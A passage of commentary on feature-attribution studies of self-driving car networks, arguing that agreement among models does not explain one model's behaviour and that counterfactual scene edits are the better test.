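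This is an improvement for learning about the world. The networks in their study ranked features in almost unrelated orders, so a researcher who examined just one would have had little basis for a claim about traffic. Wang and colleagues' results also support using disagreement among models as a warning about importance rankings. However, a possible reason for a good model's prediction is not necessarily a possible cause of the car's action. Agreement among the models would not establish which reasons are valid either, since most of them could have learned the same accidental pattern in the training data.

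The new question does not help someone who has to check a particular model. Suppose a car brakes sharply on an empty road and causes an accident, and investigators need to know what its network responded to. If 31 other networks would have braked because of a pedestrian's shadow, but this one responded to a sticker on a road sign, relying on the consensus would lead the investigators to blame the shadow and leave the fault uncorrected. They would learn more by removing the sticker from the recorded scene and running the same network again.

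Spieker and colleagues also propose training models to give more stable explanations, for example by rewarding them for relying on objects that people have labelled as relevant. This might produce better models, but the explanations would be less useful for finding faults. A network that has learned to produce the attributions people expect may do so even when something else determines its output, so a plausible attribution would no longer be good evidence that the network works as intended. Engineers could still test such a network by changing the scene and observing its output.
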